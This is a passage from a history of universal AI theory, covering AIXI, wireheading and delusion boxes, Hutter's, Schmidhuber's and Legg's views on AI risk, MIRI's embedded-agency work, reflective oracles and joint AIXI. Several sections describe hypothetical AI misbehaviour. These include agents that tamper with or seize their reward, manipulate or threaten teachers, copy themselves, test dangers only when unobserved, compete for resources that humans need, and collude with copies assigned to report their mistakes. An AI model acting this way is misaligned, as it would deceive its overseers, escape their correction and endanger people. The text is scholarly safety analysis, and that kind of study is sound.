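His formal example has three hidden bits, s, r and v. In each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is normally 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise. Each step also has a 1 in 100 chance that s gets the opposite value. If s, r and v start as 1, 0, 0, they normally become 0, 1, 0 and then 1, 0, 1. The pattern repeats every seven steps unless a random change interrupts it.

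The agent can see s and v but not r. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets an action bit to the same value as r, and 0 otherwise. It also has a switch, called a delusion box, that replaces its view of s and v with any values it likes. An agent that got utility for seeing s and v both equal to 1 would turn the switch on and leave it on.

Hibbard's agent gains nothing from false values, because its utility depends on r. With the switch off, it always knows r, which equals the s it saw one step earlier. With the switch on, it has to infer r from its model without seeing the random changes. Its first uncertain guess is right 99% of the time, but its accuracy falls to about 66% after about 100 steps without observations and keeps falling towards 50%. The agent therefore leaves the switch off.

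In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard explained why this does not contradict Ring and Orseau. Their self-deluding agents calculate utility from observations alone. His agent also takes its own actions into account, so after turning on the switch it can allow for what it can no longer observe.

The example depends on some randomness in the world, because without the random changes, an agent that had learned the model could predict r forever and would lose nothing by turning the switch on. The agent also has to learn an accurate model first. For this stage, Hibbard gave it a separate training utility, and suggested the one used by Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. He was not very worried about inaccurate models, because they cause simpler failures than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

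The designers must also be able to identify the right part of a model they have not yet seen, which is harder. In Hibbard's example, they specify r as the only environment variable that the agent does not observe. No such short description identifies human happiness in a learned model of the world. A model might predict every observation correctly and still have no single variable for happiness, or have several that resemble it. Dai had expected this difficulty, which does not arise in Hibbard's example because the example is so small.

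Everitt and Hutter also showed that calculating utility from states does not rule out wireheading. The state of the world includes the agent's sensors and any changes it has made to them, so a utility function that depends on the state can still value a sensor reading. For a cleaning robot, "the room is clean" and "the camera shows a clean room" are both facts about the world, but valuing the second rewards tampering with the camera. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit from those they analysed. His example does avoid the problem, but it does so because r lies outside the agent's control, and a designer would have to ensure this separately in each new case.

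At the 2012 conference, Hibbard extended his design to cover survival and resources. He objected to Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent has no motives apart from its utility function, and he preferred "unintended instrumental actions". He argued that an agent whose utility function rises with people's health and well-being will not take resources from them when this would make them worse off.

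Such a function is hard to write because people cannot describe their own values accurately. Hibbard suggested learning these values with two agents. The first only watches people, builds a model of the world that includes what each person values, and reports the model. It does not predict what people will do with its report, so it has no reason to distort it.

The second agent acts in the world. It judges possible futures by how much the modelled people like them, according to the values those people had at the start. If it used their future values instead, it could do well by making people easier to please, much as the gardening robot pestered its owner. To gather enough data for the first agent, Hibbard relied on many safe human-level AI systems to talk to people and act in its place, so the plan cannot begin until such systems exist.

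These papers soon influenced how the Singularity Institute described the problem. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 chapter from the Institute, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cited Ring and Orseau when they set reward-seeking agents aside. They suggested that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. AIXI as Hutter defined it does not model itself, but Ring and Orseau's mortal agents do take account of changes to their code. Muehlhauser and Helm concentrated instead on agents that value states of affairs, citing Dewey and Hibbard.

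In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the proposed solutions to wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. He concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

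## What Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg have said about danger

Ring, Orseau and Hibbard studied idealised agents. In essays and interviews from 2006 on, Schmidhuber, Hutter and Legg said what they expected real machines to do to people. Their predictions differ considerably, although all three worked with the same theory.

### Schmidhuber on accelerating history (2006 and 2007)

Schmidhuber's early essays about the future are mostly about timing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed turning points in human history that seem to arrive at intervals that keep halving. He measured time in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from a point around 2040 that he called Omega. People began to spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes before Omega and began to farm 128 lifetimes before it. Printing began in China 16 lifetimes before Omega, and the age of the personal computer and the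 Web falls half a lifetime before it. He allowed an error of about 10% in each date. If the intervals keep halving, infinitely many of them fit before Omega.

The list has an entry for 2030, an eighth of a lifetime before Omega. In a companion essay for a July 2006 conference in Ascona, Schmidhuber wondered whether practical Gödel machines would by then start a "runaway evolution of continually self-improving superminds". He did not discuss in either essay whether this would harm anyone.

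Schmidhuber himself gave the best argument against the list. He was very interested in witnessing Omega and, having been born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040, so he might have picked events that fitted his wishes. A historian in 1525 could have made the same mistake. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, history would have converged in 1540. He suggested that people may give equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past, which would make every generation see events speeding up towards its own time. Without the list, the 2040 date rests on his forecast that computers would keep getting about 1,000 times faster every decade.

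### Two sets of answers from 2011

A LessWrong contributor emailed AI researchers questions about risk, and Schmidhuber's replies appear in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011). He put the probability of badly made AI wiping people out at "Low for the next few months". He thought it likely that within a few decades an AI at or below human level would rewrite itself into something vastly superhuman in hours or days. His main reason was that some of his group's work, including the Gödel machine, seemed "almost there".

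Schmidhuber considered whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before they build general AI, and thought that attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes working code for a self-improving AI that accepts any utility function, many users will give it many different goals, some of which conflict with human goals. The laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply, and the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good.

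This argument depends on there being many developers, because even a perfect method for making an AI friendly has no effect on people who choose not to use it. One reader replied that anyone who finds such a method should therefore not publish it. Another saw a conflict with Schmidhuber's forecast of rapid self-improvement, since a machine that became vastly superhuman in days might take over before it had any rivals. The first machine's goal would then matter enormously, and work on making it friendly would be worth doing. A third reader doubted that a takeover would be so quick, because a machine with no physical means of acting could run into practical obstacles.

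Legg answered similar questions in the same year, soon after co-founding DeepMind. Assuming no catastrophe halted progress, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the chance of this happening within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%. He did not know, and he thought nobody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI was badly made, so his range is not an estimate of the overall risk. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

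Legg was less sure than Schmidhuber about rapid self-improvement. He expected the builders of the first human-level system to make it significantly superhuman before it began to improve itself. He thought this self-improvement might be very fast, or might be impossible because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in safety research. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to say how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but that an abstract analysis with no concrete system in view would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers could first study a range of possible designs, check which are safe and build only those. If Legg was right, someone who fears AI has a reason to help develop it,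 but the understanding needed for safety may arrive only shortly before the danger. In a 2009 talk, Legg had already predicted that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s.

Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until researchers believed they might live to see human-level AI. He also worried that once they believed this, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

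### Hutter on AIXI in human society (2012)

In his 2012 overview of universal AI, Hutter imagined giving a humanoid robot, such as Honda's ASIMO, an AIXI brain and releasing it into society. Its reward would depend on its own condition, such as its battery level, and on rewards and punishments from teachers. He wrote that some questions had to be investigated rigorously "before risking this experiment". The table combines his brief answers to them in the overview with those in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, an article from the same month (Hutter, 2012).

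| Question about AIXI | Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| Will it trust a teacher? | Yes, because it learns faster that way |
| Will it hack its reward? | Probably not, because it would die and lose later reward |
| Will it manipulate or threaten its teachers? | Probably |
| Will it copy itself? | Probably, if it believes copies would serve its goals |
| Will it kill itself? | Only if its upbringing leads it to expect heaven |
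| Will it be a psychopath or killer, or friendly? | Open |

In his answer about hacking, Hutter repeated the argument from his 2005 book, adding a reference to Ring and Orseau. He suggested that a pure reward maximiser might be friendly if altruism is an extended form of egoism. He hoped that mathematics might one day settle whether a superintelligence would be benign or would "kill or enslave humans". In 2012 he therefore saw this as a serious question that his theory had not answered.

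### "Can Intelligence Explode?"

Hutter wrote the article in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines. The economist Robin Hanson, who had also responded to Chalmers, wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter's reply was the best apart from his own.

Hutter first separates speed from intelligence. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and double the speed of those computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. But a mind that runs faster does not necessarily make better decisions, particularly if everything around it speeds up too.

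He then imagines a society of intelligent programs (the insiders) living in a virtual world, watched by ordinary humans (the outsiders). If the whole virtual world sped up, the insiders would notice only if they looked out and saw the outside world slowing down. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through almost three years for each day outside. The outsiders could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. In the end they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone being able to observe it.

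Whether the outsiders are in danger depends on how the virtual world grows. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Hutter compares the outsiders' position to watching a black hole from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. The outsiders then have to compete for resources with more intelligent beings, and would "probably only have the option to flee". Eventually the virtual world would expand too fast for them to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". Hutter believed that uploading a human mind to a computer would preserve its identity and consciousness, so for him conversion would not necessarily mean death. He thought technology in 2012 was growing both inward and outward.

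He also explains why the insiders would want more resources. People could choose the goals of the first AIs, "but ultimately we will lose control", because AIs would then build other AIs. AIs that tried to acquire computing resources would get more of them and spread until they made up most of the society. They would limit their hostility only when doing so was in their own interest.

Omohundro argued that almost any capable agent would seek resources as a means to its own goal. Hutter's argument works even if most agents don't seek resources, as long as some do and pass that goal on. If these agents start with 1% of a society's computing power, and theirs grows by 10% a month while the rest grows by 5%, they will have more than half after 99 months. The argument fails if one agent, or a tightly controlled society, prevents the competition. Hutter thought a world without this competition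 could be more peaceful, but might require giving up privacy and much individual freedom.

In the article, Hutter raises the less familiar danger that life would lose its value long before any intelligence explosion. People value lives partly because they are hard to replace, whereas a program is easy to copy and restore from a backup. Hutter expected that freezing, modifying or killing AIs might become ethically acceptable, and that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research for almost nothing.

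Hutter drew one reason to doubt that intelligence could explode from the Legg–Hutter measure. No agent can score higher on it than AIXI, so gains must eventually shrink as agents approach that limit. But he did not find this very reassuring, because a tiny lead might decide which agent survives.

### Schmidhuber's curious machines and the competition for resources

Schmidhuber's main argument against fearing such a future starts from his theory of curiosity. In his 2006 essays, he described an agent that earns reward whenever its predictions improve. For example, it earns reward from an experiment that cuts its errors from 40% to 30%, but none from a phenomenon it already predicts perfectly or from random noise, which it cannot learn to predict. This avoids one weakness of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which might watch coin tosses forever.

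Schmidhuber expects curious machines to be interested mainly in one another, much as people are more interested in people than in ants. He also expects them to leave Earth because most resources are elsewhere. The planet receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. In remarks collected by organism.earth, he predicts that AIs will spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe, where humans "won't be able to follow". He compares the change to the origin of life.

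But an AI that is indifferent to humans could still harm them. Sotala (2007) pointed out in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* that people who burn down a forest to build luxury houses are not hostile to the animals in it. The comparison with ants is no more reassuring, since builders seldom check a site for nests. Hutter's outward explosion could likewise harm outsiders without any hatred of them.

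The problem remains despite the size of space. Suppose a machine values every unit of energy equally and can collect two billion units around the sun, one of which now reaches Earth. It would still gain from taking that last unit, so it leaves Earth alone only if doing so would lose it more energy than it gains. People might cause such a loss by defending themselves, but probably not against a machine far more capable than they are. The problem is worse early on, because machines built on Earth would need its materials and energy for their first factories and rockets.

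Schmidhuber has suggested that curious machines would at first be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, and would have reason to protect both until they understood them. This answers part of the objection, because a curious machine would lose something by destroying what it wants to study. But its reason to protect them would end once it had nothing more to learn from them. The machine might also need only a few people, or detailed records of them, and curiosity could motivate harmful experiments.

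His 2011 answers weaken the argument further. He expected users to give AIs many different goals, so not all of them would be curious. He also expected competition for physical resources to determine which AIs prevailed. Machines shaped by that competition are unlikely to leave a usable planet alone just because its inhabitants don't interest them.

### Statements from 2022 to 2026

In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Schmidhuber said the fears behind it were misplaced. According to *‘Father of AI’ says tech fears misplaced* (2023), he argued that countries with different goals would never all join a moratorium. This is a reason to think a pause would fail, but it does not show that AI is safe.

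In a later conversation, *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he addressed the fear that a few companies will control AI. He predicted that a data centre worth $500 billion today would be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, as small computers running open-source software took over its work, and that everyone would then own cheap, powerful AI. That may prevent a monopoly, but he had earlier thought it hopeless to keep every AI friendly in that situation.

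In 2022 Hutter co-wrote a stronger warning than any he gave in 2012. He, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of its reward, with catastrophic results.

Legg has barely changed his forecast for AGI. He told TIME that he first predicted it for 2028 more than two decades ago. He also recalled raising the risks of AGI in conversation to see how people reacted, since many found such talk "completely bonkers". In May 2023, he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Frontier Voices, which dates his forecast to 2009, reports that he repeated it on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, when he expected "minimal AGI" in one to five years, and probably in about two. By this he means an AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would surprise us in a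 person. Full AGI would cover everything the human mind can do, including inventing new physics, and superintelligence would go beyond that.

### Were they optimists?

Legg has ranked AI among the gravest dangers since at least 2011, but he is also optimistic about what it could achieve. In an undated interview on Fandom's *Scenario*, he said that before he died he would love to invent a powerful AGI and "have it make the world a much better place".

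Hutter expected his theory to speed up progress towards general AI. In "Can Intelligence Explode?" he deliberately avoided saying which futures were desirable, partly because he doubted how much choice people have. He thought preventing AI research would be politically very difficult, though not impossible. He suggested a possible universal value, the long-term survival of at least one conscious species, not necessarily human, that appreciates the universe.

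Schmidhuber fits the description best, but his optimism is mainly about the future of intelligence. He expects it to fill the universe and finds that prospect magnificent. His argument that people will be safe meanwhile depends largely on the machines being more interested in other things than in people.

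## Theories of an agent that is part of its world (2012 to 2025)

Hutter's questions about a robot with an AIXI brain don't address a problem with the equation, which treats AIXI as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can hurt them. A real robot's computer is part of its environment, so it can overheat, lose power or be hit by a falling object.

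Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, made this one of their main subjects. AIXI was a useful reference point because one exact equation covers vision, language, planning and any other task with a suitable reward. It also assumes unlimited computation, so faster hardware would not fix its failures. Some AIXI researchers had called it a mathematical solution to the AI problem, which would leave only the task of approximating it. The MIRI researchers thought even a good approximation would inherit AIXI's mistake about its own place in the world.

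### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky's example of the mistake is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) developed the argument as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

When AIXI evaluates a plan, the programs in its prior supply only the environment's responses. Its later choices come from the formula, so no program can represent an event that stops AIXI from choosing. Xia suggests pointing a scanner at AIXI's own circuits. AIXI could then learn to predict every scanner reading, but it would still calculate as if its later actions came from an undamaged formula with an undamaged memory.

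Xia also suggests adding programs that stop, so that AIXI can represent death. Bensinger replies that AIXI would consider them improbable. Suppose one program predicts everything AIXI has seen and carries on in the same way after the anvil falls. A longer program makes the same predictions but has an extra 20-bit rule that ends all observations when the anvil lands. The longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Both fit all the data from before the fall, so the ratio stays the same for as long as AIXI could use it.

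Trainers could instead punish AIXI whenever it goes near a cliff. But AIXI might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom, so to deter it, the punishment it expects would have to be about as large as all the reward it could otherwise earn. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there. It would learn to avoid only what it expects its trainers to punish, so it may not avoid a danger they fail to recognise.

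In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger proposes an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. Each universe would come with "bridge" rules that map physical events to the agent's observations. Such an agent could consider what happens to its experience if those physical events stop. Bensinger had no formal version of the proposal and conceded that it might have worse flaws than AIXI.

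### Could AIXI learn to protect itself?

Bensinger showed a draft to AIXI researchers and published anonymous comments from three of them. One denied that AIXI needs to understand death, arguing that for an agent that cares only about reward, dying is equivalent to seeing black and getting the lowest reward forever, and AIXI's prior includes programs that predict this. The researcher said AIXI could also handle interference with the robot, because an environment in which action 1 starts to have the effect of action 2 after cycle 718 is still computable.

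This weakens the argument about the 20-bit rule, because a program that models the physics of a camera needs no extra rule to predict that a crushed camera sends no picture. Bensinger thought AIXI might still expect to influence the world after its body was gone, perhaps by telepathy.

The researcher added that no learner, human or artificial, knows that an anvil is harmful before it has relevant experience. One reader, a parent, agreed and said their own children would have maimed or killed themselves without supervision. Bensinger accepted that experience is necessary. He said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and develop one later.

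Another reader described how this might happen. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines that are in different cities and share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, AIXI loses its sensors and motors in that city. After a few losses, a short program predicts that losing a machine means losing control there, and AIXI can extend the pattern to the last machine. The example depends on the machines sharing one stream of observations. AIXI would learn less from watching a separate twin be destroyed, because its own observations would continue.

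Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He points out that people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works with him, disagreed for some time, until they found that they were using different definitions of how AIXI treats past actions it would not have chosen.

Suppose engineers use a magnet to interfere harmlessly with AIXI's computer, so that the formula selects "left" but the robot's arm moves right. Under one definition, AIXI accepts "right" as the action it took and learns nothing about its hardware. Under the other, it recalculates what it would have chosen and finds "left". Because the camera shows the arm moving right, AIXI learns that a magnet near the computer changes the effects of its choices. It could then infer from the same physics that dropping an anvil on the computer would change those effects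 permanently.

Wyeth proved that an AIXI of the second kind handles any computable interference as well as an ordinary AIXI handles an environment that sometimes swaps its actions. This is a good answer to the anvil problem, as long as the engineers run the harmless experiments before giving the robot powerful motors. The result does not settle how an approximation of AIXI would value extra computing power.

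People are a poor example for either side. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves severely, even though they know they have bodies. This suggests that people protect themselves partly because pain is a built-in punishment signal, whatever they believe about souls.

### Games that depend on the agent's own program

AIXI can thus learn about damage that changes the effects of its actions. Deliberately changing its own program is a separate problem, which MIRI cared about because a self-improving AI would have to do it. MIRI already knew from the Löbian obstacle that such changes are hard to justify by proof.

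Nate Soares of MIRI designed a game that AIXItl can never win. In Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can read one another's programs, one robot has cargo worth $1 and another, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if the first eight registers of the other robot's memory contain a simple program certain to hand over the $1. A short fixed program wins easily. A robot running AIXItl loses no matter how many times it plays, because AIXItl controls only the register that holds its output.

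In Soares's other game, which needs no mind-reading, a robot and Omega each earn 2 if both cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but working out how takes so much computation that the robot heats up. A cautious Omega defects whenever it detects the heat, and then both earn 1. The robot should therefore avoid heavy computation. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and cannot decide to run fewer, so it always earns 1.

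Neither game contradicts Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, because the theorem assumes that a program affects the world only through its output. A reader proposed getting around this restriction with a larger program that lets AIXItl write the robot's entire code, runs that code for a while and then restores AIXItl from a backup. This might win the trade with Omega, but whoever designed the backup would have solved the hardest part, and AIXItl would have no control over the backup.

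### Orseau and Ring's agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring had already abandoned the boundary between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is a string of bits in the environment's memory. The environment runs these bits and can also change them. In simplified form, the best agent is

π* = arg max Σ_h ρ(h | π) × u(h), over all strings π of at most l bits.

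Here ρ is a prior over what the world will do once it contains the string π, h is a possible history and u is its utility. AIXI takes a maximum in every cycle, but this formula takes only one, when the designers decide which bits to put into the world, and physics determines what happens after that.

For example, suppose a robot has five seconds to leave a burning room. One program needs ten seconds to calculate the shortest route, while another finds a longer route in one second and gets out in time. The faster program scores higher under the formula, whereas AIXI's definition leaves out computation time. The formula also covers memory limits, damage and self-modification without special treatment. An anvil hitting the agent is one more event that rearranges bits, and a string that tends to drop anvils on itself has low expected utility.

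Most of the theory no longer applies to this more realistic model. The agent no longer has a guaranteed cycle of actions and observations, so there is no theorem that its predictions improve with experience. The formula does not specify whether the best string is a learner, a fixed list of instructions or something that immediately builds a different machine, nor does it specify which bits count as the agent a minute later. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

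### The grain-of-truth problem

Even an AIXI that nobody can damage cannot model another AIXI in its world, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. It therefore gives no weight to the hypothesis that the other agent is like itself. AIXItl has the same problem with a copy of itself.

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, each acting optimally on its beliefs about the others. They showed that if every player assigns some positive probability to the strategies the others really use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The hard part is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which of them the others use.

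*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its set contains strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on, plus one that defects only after the opponent does. A player who is unsure which of these it faces does best by cooperating until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and this strategy is also in the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

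Enlarging AIXI's set of hypotheses usually doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent that averages over the larger set is usually harder to compute than anything in it, so the set still doesn't include the agent. Hutter included the problem in his 2009 list of open questions.

### Reflective oracles

The solution came from MIRI. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code and have unlimited time. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, neither ever finishes, because every simulation contains another simulation.

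An oracle in computing theory is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it.

1. A program asks the oracle whether some program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle while it runs.
2. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
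3. Random answers remove the liar paradox. Let M ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always said yes, M would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always saying no fails in the same way. If the oracle says yes half the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rule permits a random answer.
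4. An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half only if action 1 is better. If action 0 has a utility of 1 and action 1 has 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle says no and the agent takes action 0.
5. In matching pennies, both players choose this way. If the player who wants a match showed heads more than half the time, the opponent would always show tails. The first player would then always show tails too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent oracle makes each player show heads exactly half the time.

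There is an oracle that gives consistent answers to every question at once. The proof uses a more general form of the fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents using a reflective oracle of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle.

Classical game theory has to list the players in advance. Here the whole world is one program, and the players are any parts of it that consult the oracle. The shared oracle also determines which equilibrium they reach, whereas real players have to settle this themselves. If two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one oracle puts both on the left and another puts both on the right, so the drivers coordinate without any previous contact.

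### The solution from MIRI and Hutter's group

Leike was still Hutter's student in Canberra when he wrote the 2016 paper with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI. They considered every environment that a program with random coin flips and a reflective oracle can simulate. An AIXI-like agent averages over these environments, using a prior such as Solomonoff's. A program with the oracle can compute this average. It can also compute the best policy for the average, because choosing each action takes only one more question of the kind in step 4.

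The agent is therefore simple enough to appear in its own hypotheses. Each agent's initial hypotheses include a world that contains several such agents, which gives all of them a grain of truth. The oracle also removes the semimeasure loss by assigning the missing probability to one output or another.

An ordinary computer can approximate such an oracle. It gives rough answers to the first k questions and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers are consistent. Then it refines the answers and adds another question. When no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries different answers. Its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any moment.

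A grain of truth does not guarantee sensible play if the agents have to learn which game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins when the coins match, which happens two thirds of the time. The second could win two thirds of the time by switching to tails, but each player has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its routine, so neither experiments.

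Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that each is within a small margin ε of its best response approaches 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

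This result does not show whether the outcome is good. Permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium, and so is any behaviour after an early experiment has trapped every player in a permanently bad state, because no player can then do better.

Nine years later, Leike, Taylor and Hutter returned to the problem with Wyeth. By then Leike was at Anthropic and Hutter at Google DeepMind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and maximise expected reward. The new paper proves that such players also converge to an approximate equilibrium.

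Wyeth and Hutter call the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It is also easier to approximate than the best results for AIXI itself would suggest. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself. No one has found a natural way to choose among reflective oracles, either.

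### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI puts the agent into its own world more directly. It applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history, so the programs have to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

Under this prior, the agent's own action is evidence about the world. Suppose an agent faces a copy of itself and gives equal weight to two programs, one predicting that both will cooperate and the other that both will defect. When joint AIXI considers cooperating, it sets aside the program that predicted defection and so expects the copy to cooperate. This is close to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. AIXI's programs do not predict its actions, so it learns nothing from an action until it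 sees the response.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on an environment where the reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct next reward does not converge to 1. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero, while under AIXI's usual prior that probability stays above a fixed positive number. No program can generate such a sequence of actions, so the result describes a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions.

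The problem comes from the semimeasure loss. At some step, the predictor might give 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Dividing both numbers by their sum, which researchers call normalisation, raises the probability of the correct reward to about 0.998. The normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

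The common belief that joint AIXI fails is therefore only partly right, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. However, the positive theorem covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. It does not show that the agent correctly judges the actions it rejects, which it would need to do to act well.

### Agents that recognise similar agents

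*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Most of the team works at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. The paper extends earlier work on Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions. Each hypothesis the agents consider is a complete universe that includes the agent itself, and universes with shorter descriptions have higher prior probability.

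Such a prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. If a second agent were independent of the first, the chance that it had the same program would be about 2^(−1000). But a description of the universe can specify the second agent as a copy of the first, which might take only 20 more bits. The chance of an exact copy is then about one in a million, and a little evidence of similar behaviour can make a copy likely. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that the prior always creates some dependence between an agent's policy and its environment. They note that real AI systems often resemble one another because they share a base model or have learned similar solutions to the same task.

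This changes the answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky had used against AIXItl in 2003. Suppose the rewards are the same and an agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability q. The agent expects 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the players need not be exact copies. Decision theorists who count only what a choice causes still reject this calculation. Cooperation among similar agents can also be unwelcome, for example when one copy of an AI has the job of reporting another copy's mistakes.

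Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which every agent does as well as it can given how similar the agents really are. They prove that their agents approach a subjective version of this equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs about those similarities. As with AIXI, beliefs about untried actions may stay wrong. An agent that expects its copy to defect no matter what the agent itself does could keep defecting and never discover that the copy would have cooperated.

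## Hutter's students and the safety of reward learners (2015 to 2025)

Hutter's group in Canberra worked with MIRI on reflective oracles, but it also studied the more immediate questions of whether an agent that learns from reward would rewrite its goal, seek its own death, avoid its off switch or tamper with its reward. Leike, Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and Jarryd Martin all worked with Hutter at the Australian National University after he moved there from Lugano.

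The Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for universal AI in Lugano as basic research. In 2015, researchers in the field could also get money for safety work. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round of the first peer-reviewed grants programme for AI safety. Hutter received a grant, and so did Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, who had tried to implement the Gödel machine. The contacts listed in the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, include Jaan Tallinn, an investor in DeepMind, and Victoria Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind and wrote two papers with Hutter and Everitt.

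The group's work on self-modification grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI sponsored. An Australian research grant helped pay for the group's work on corrupted rewards.

### Three ways to value a future self

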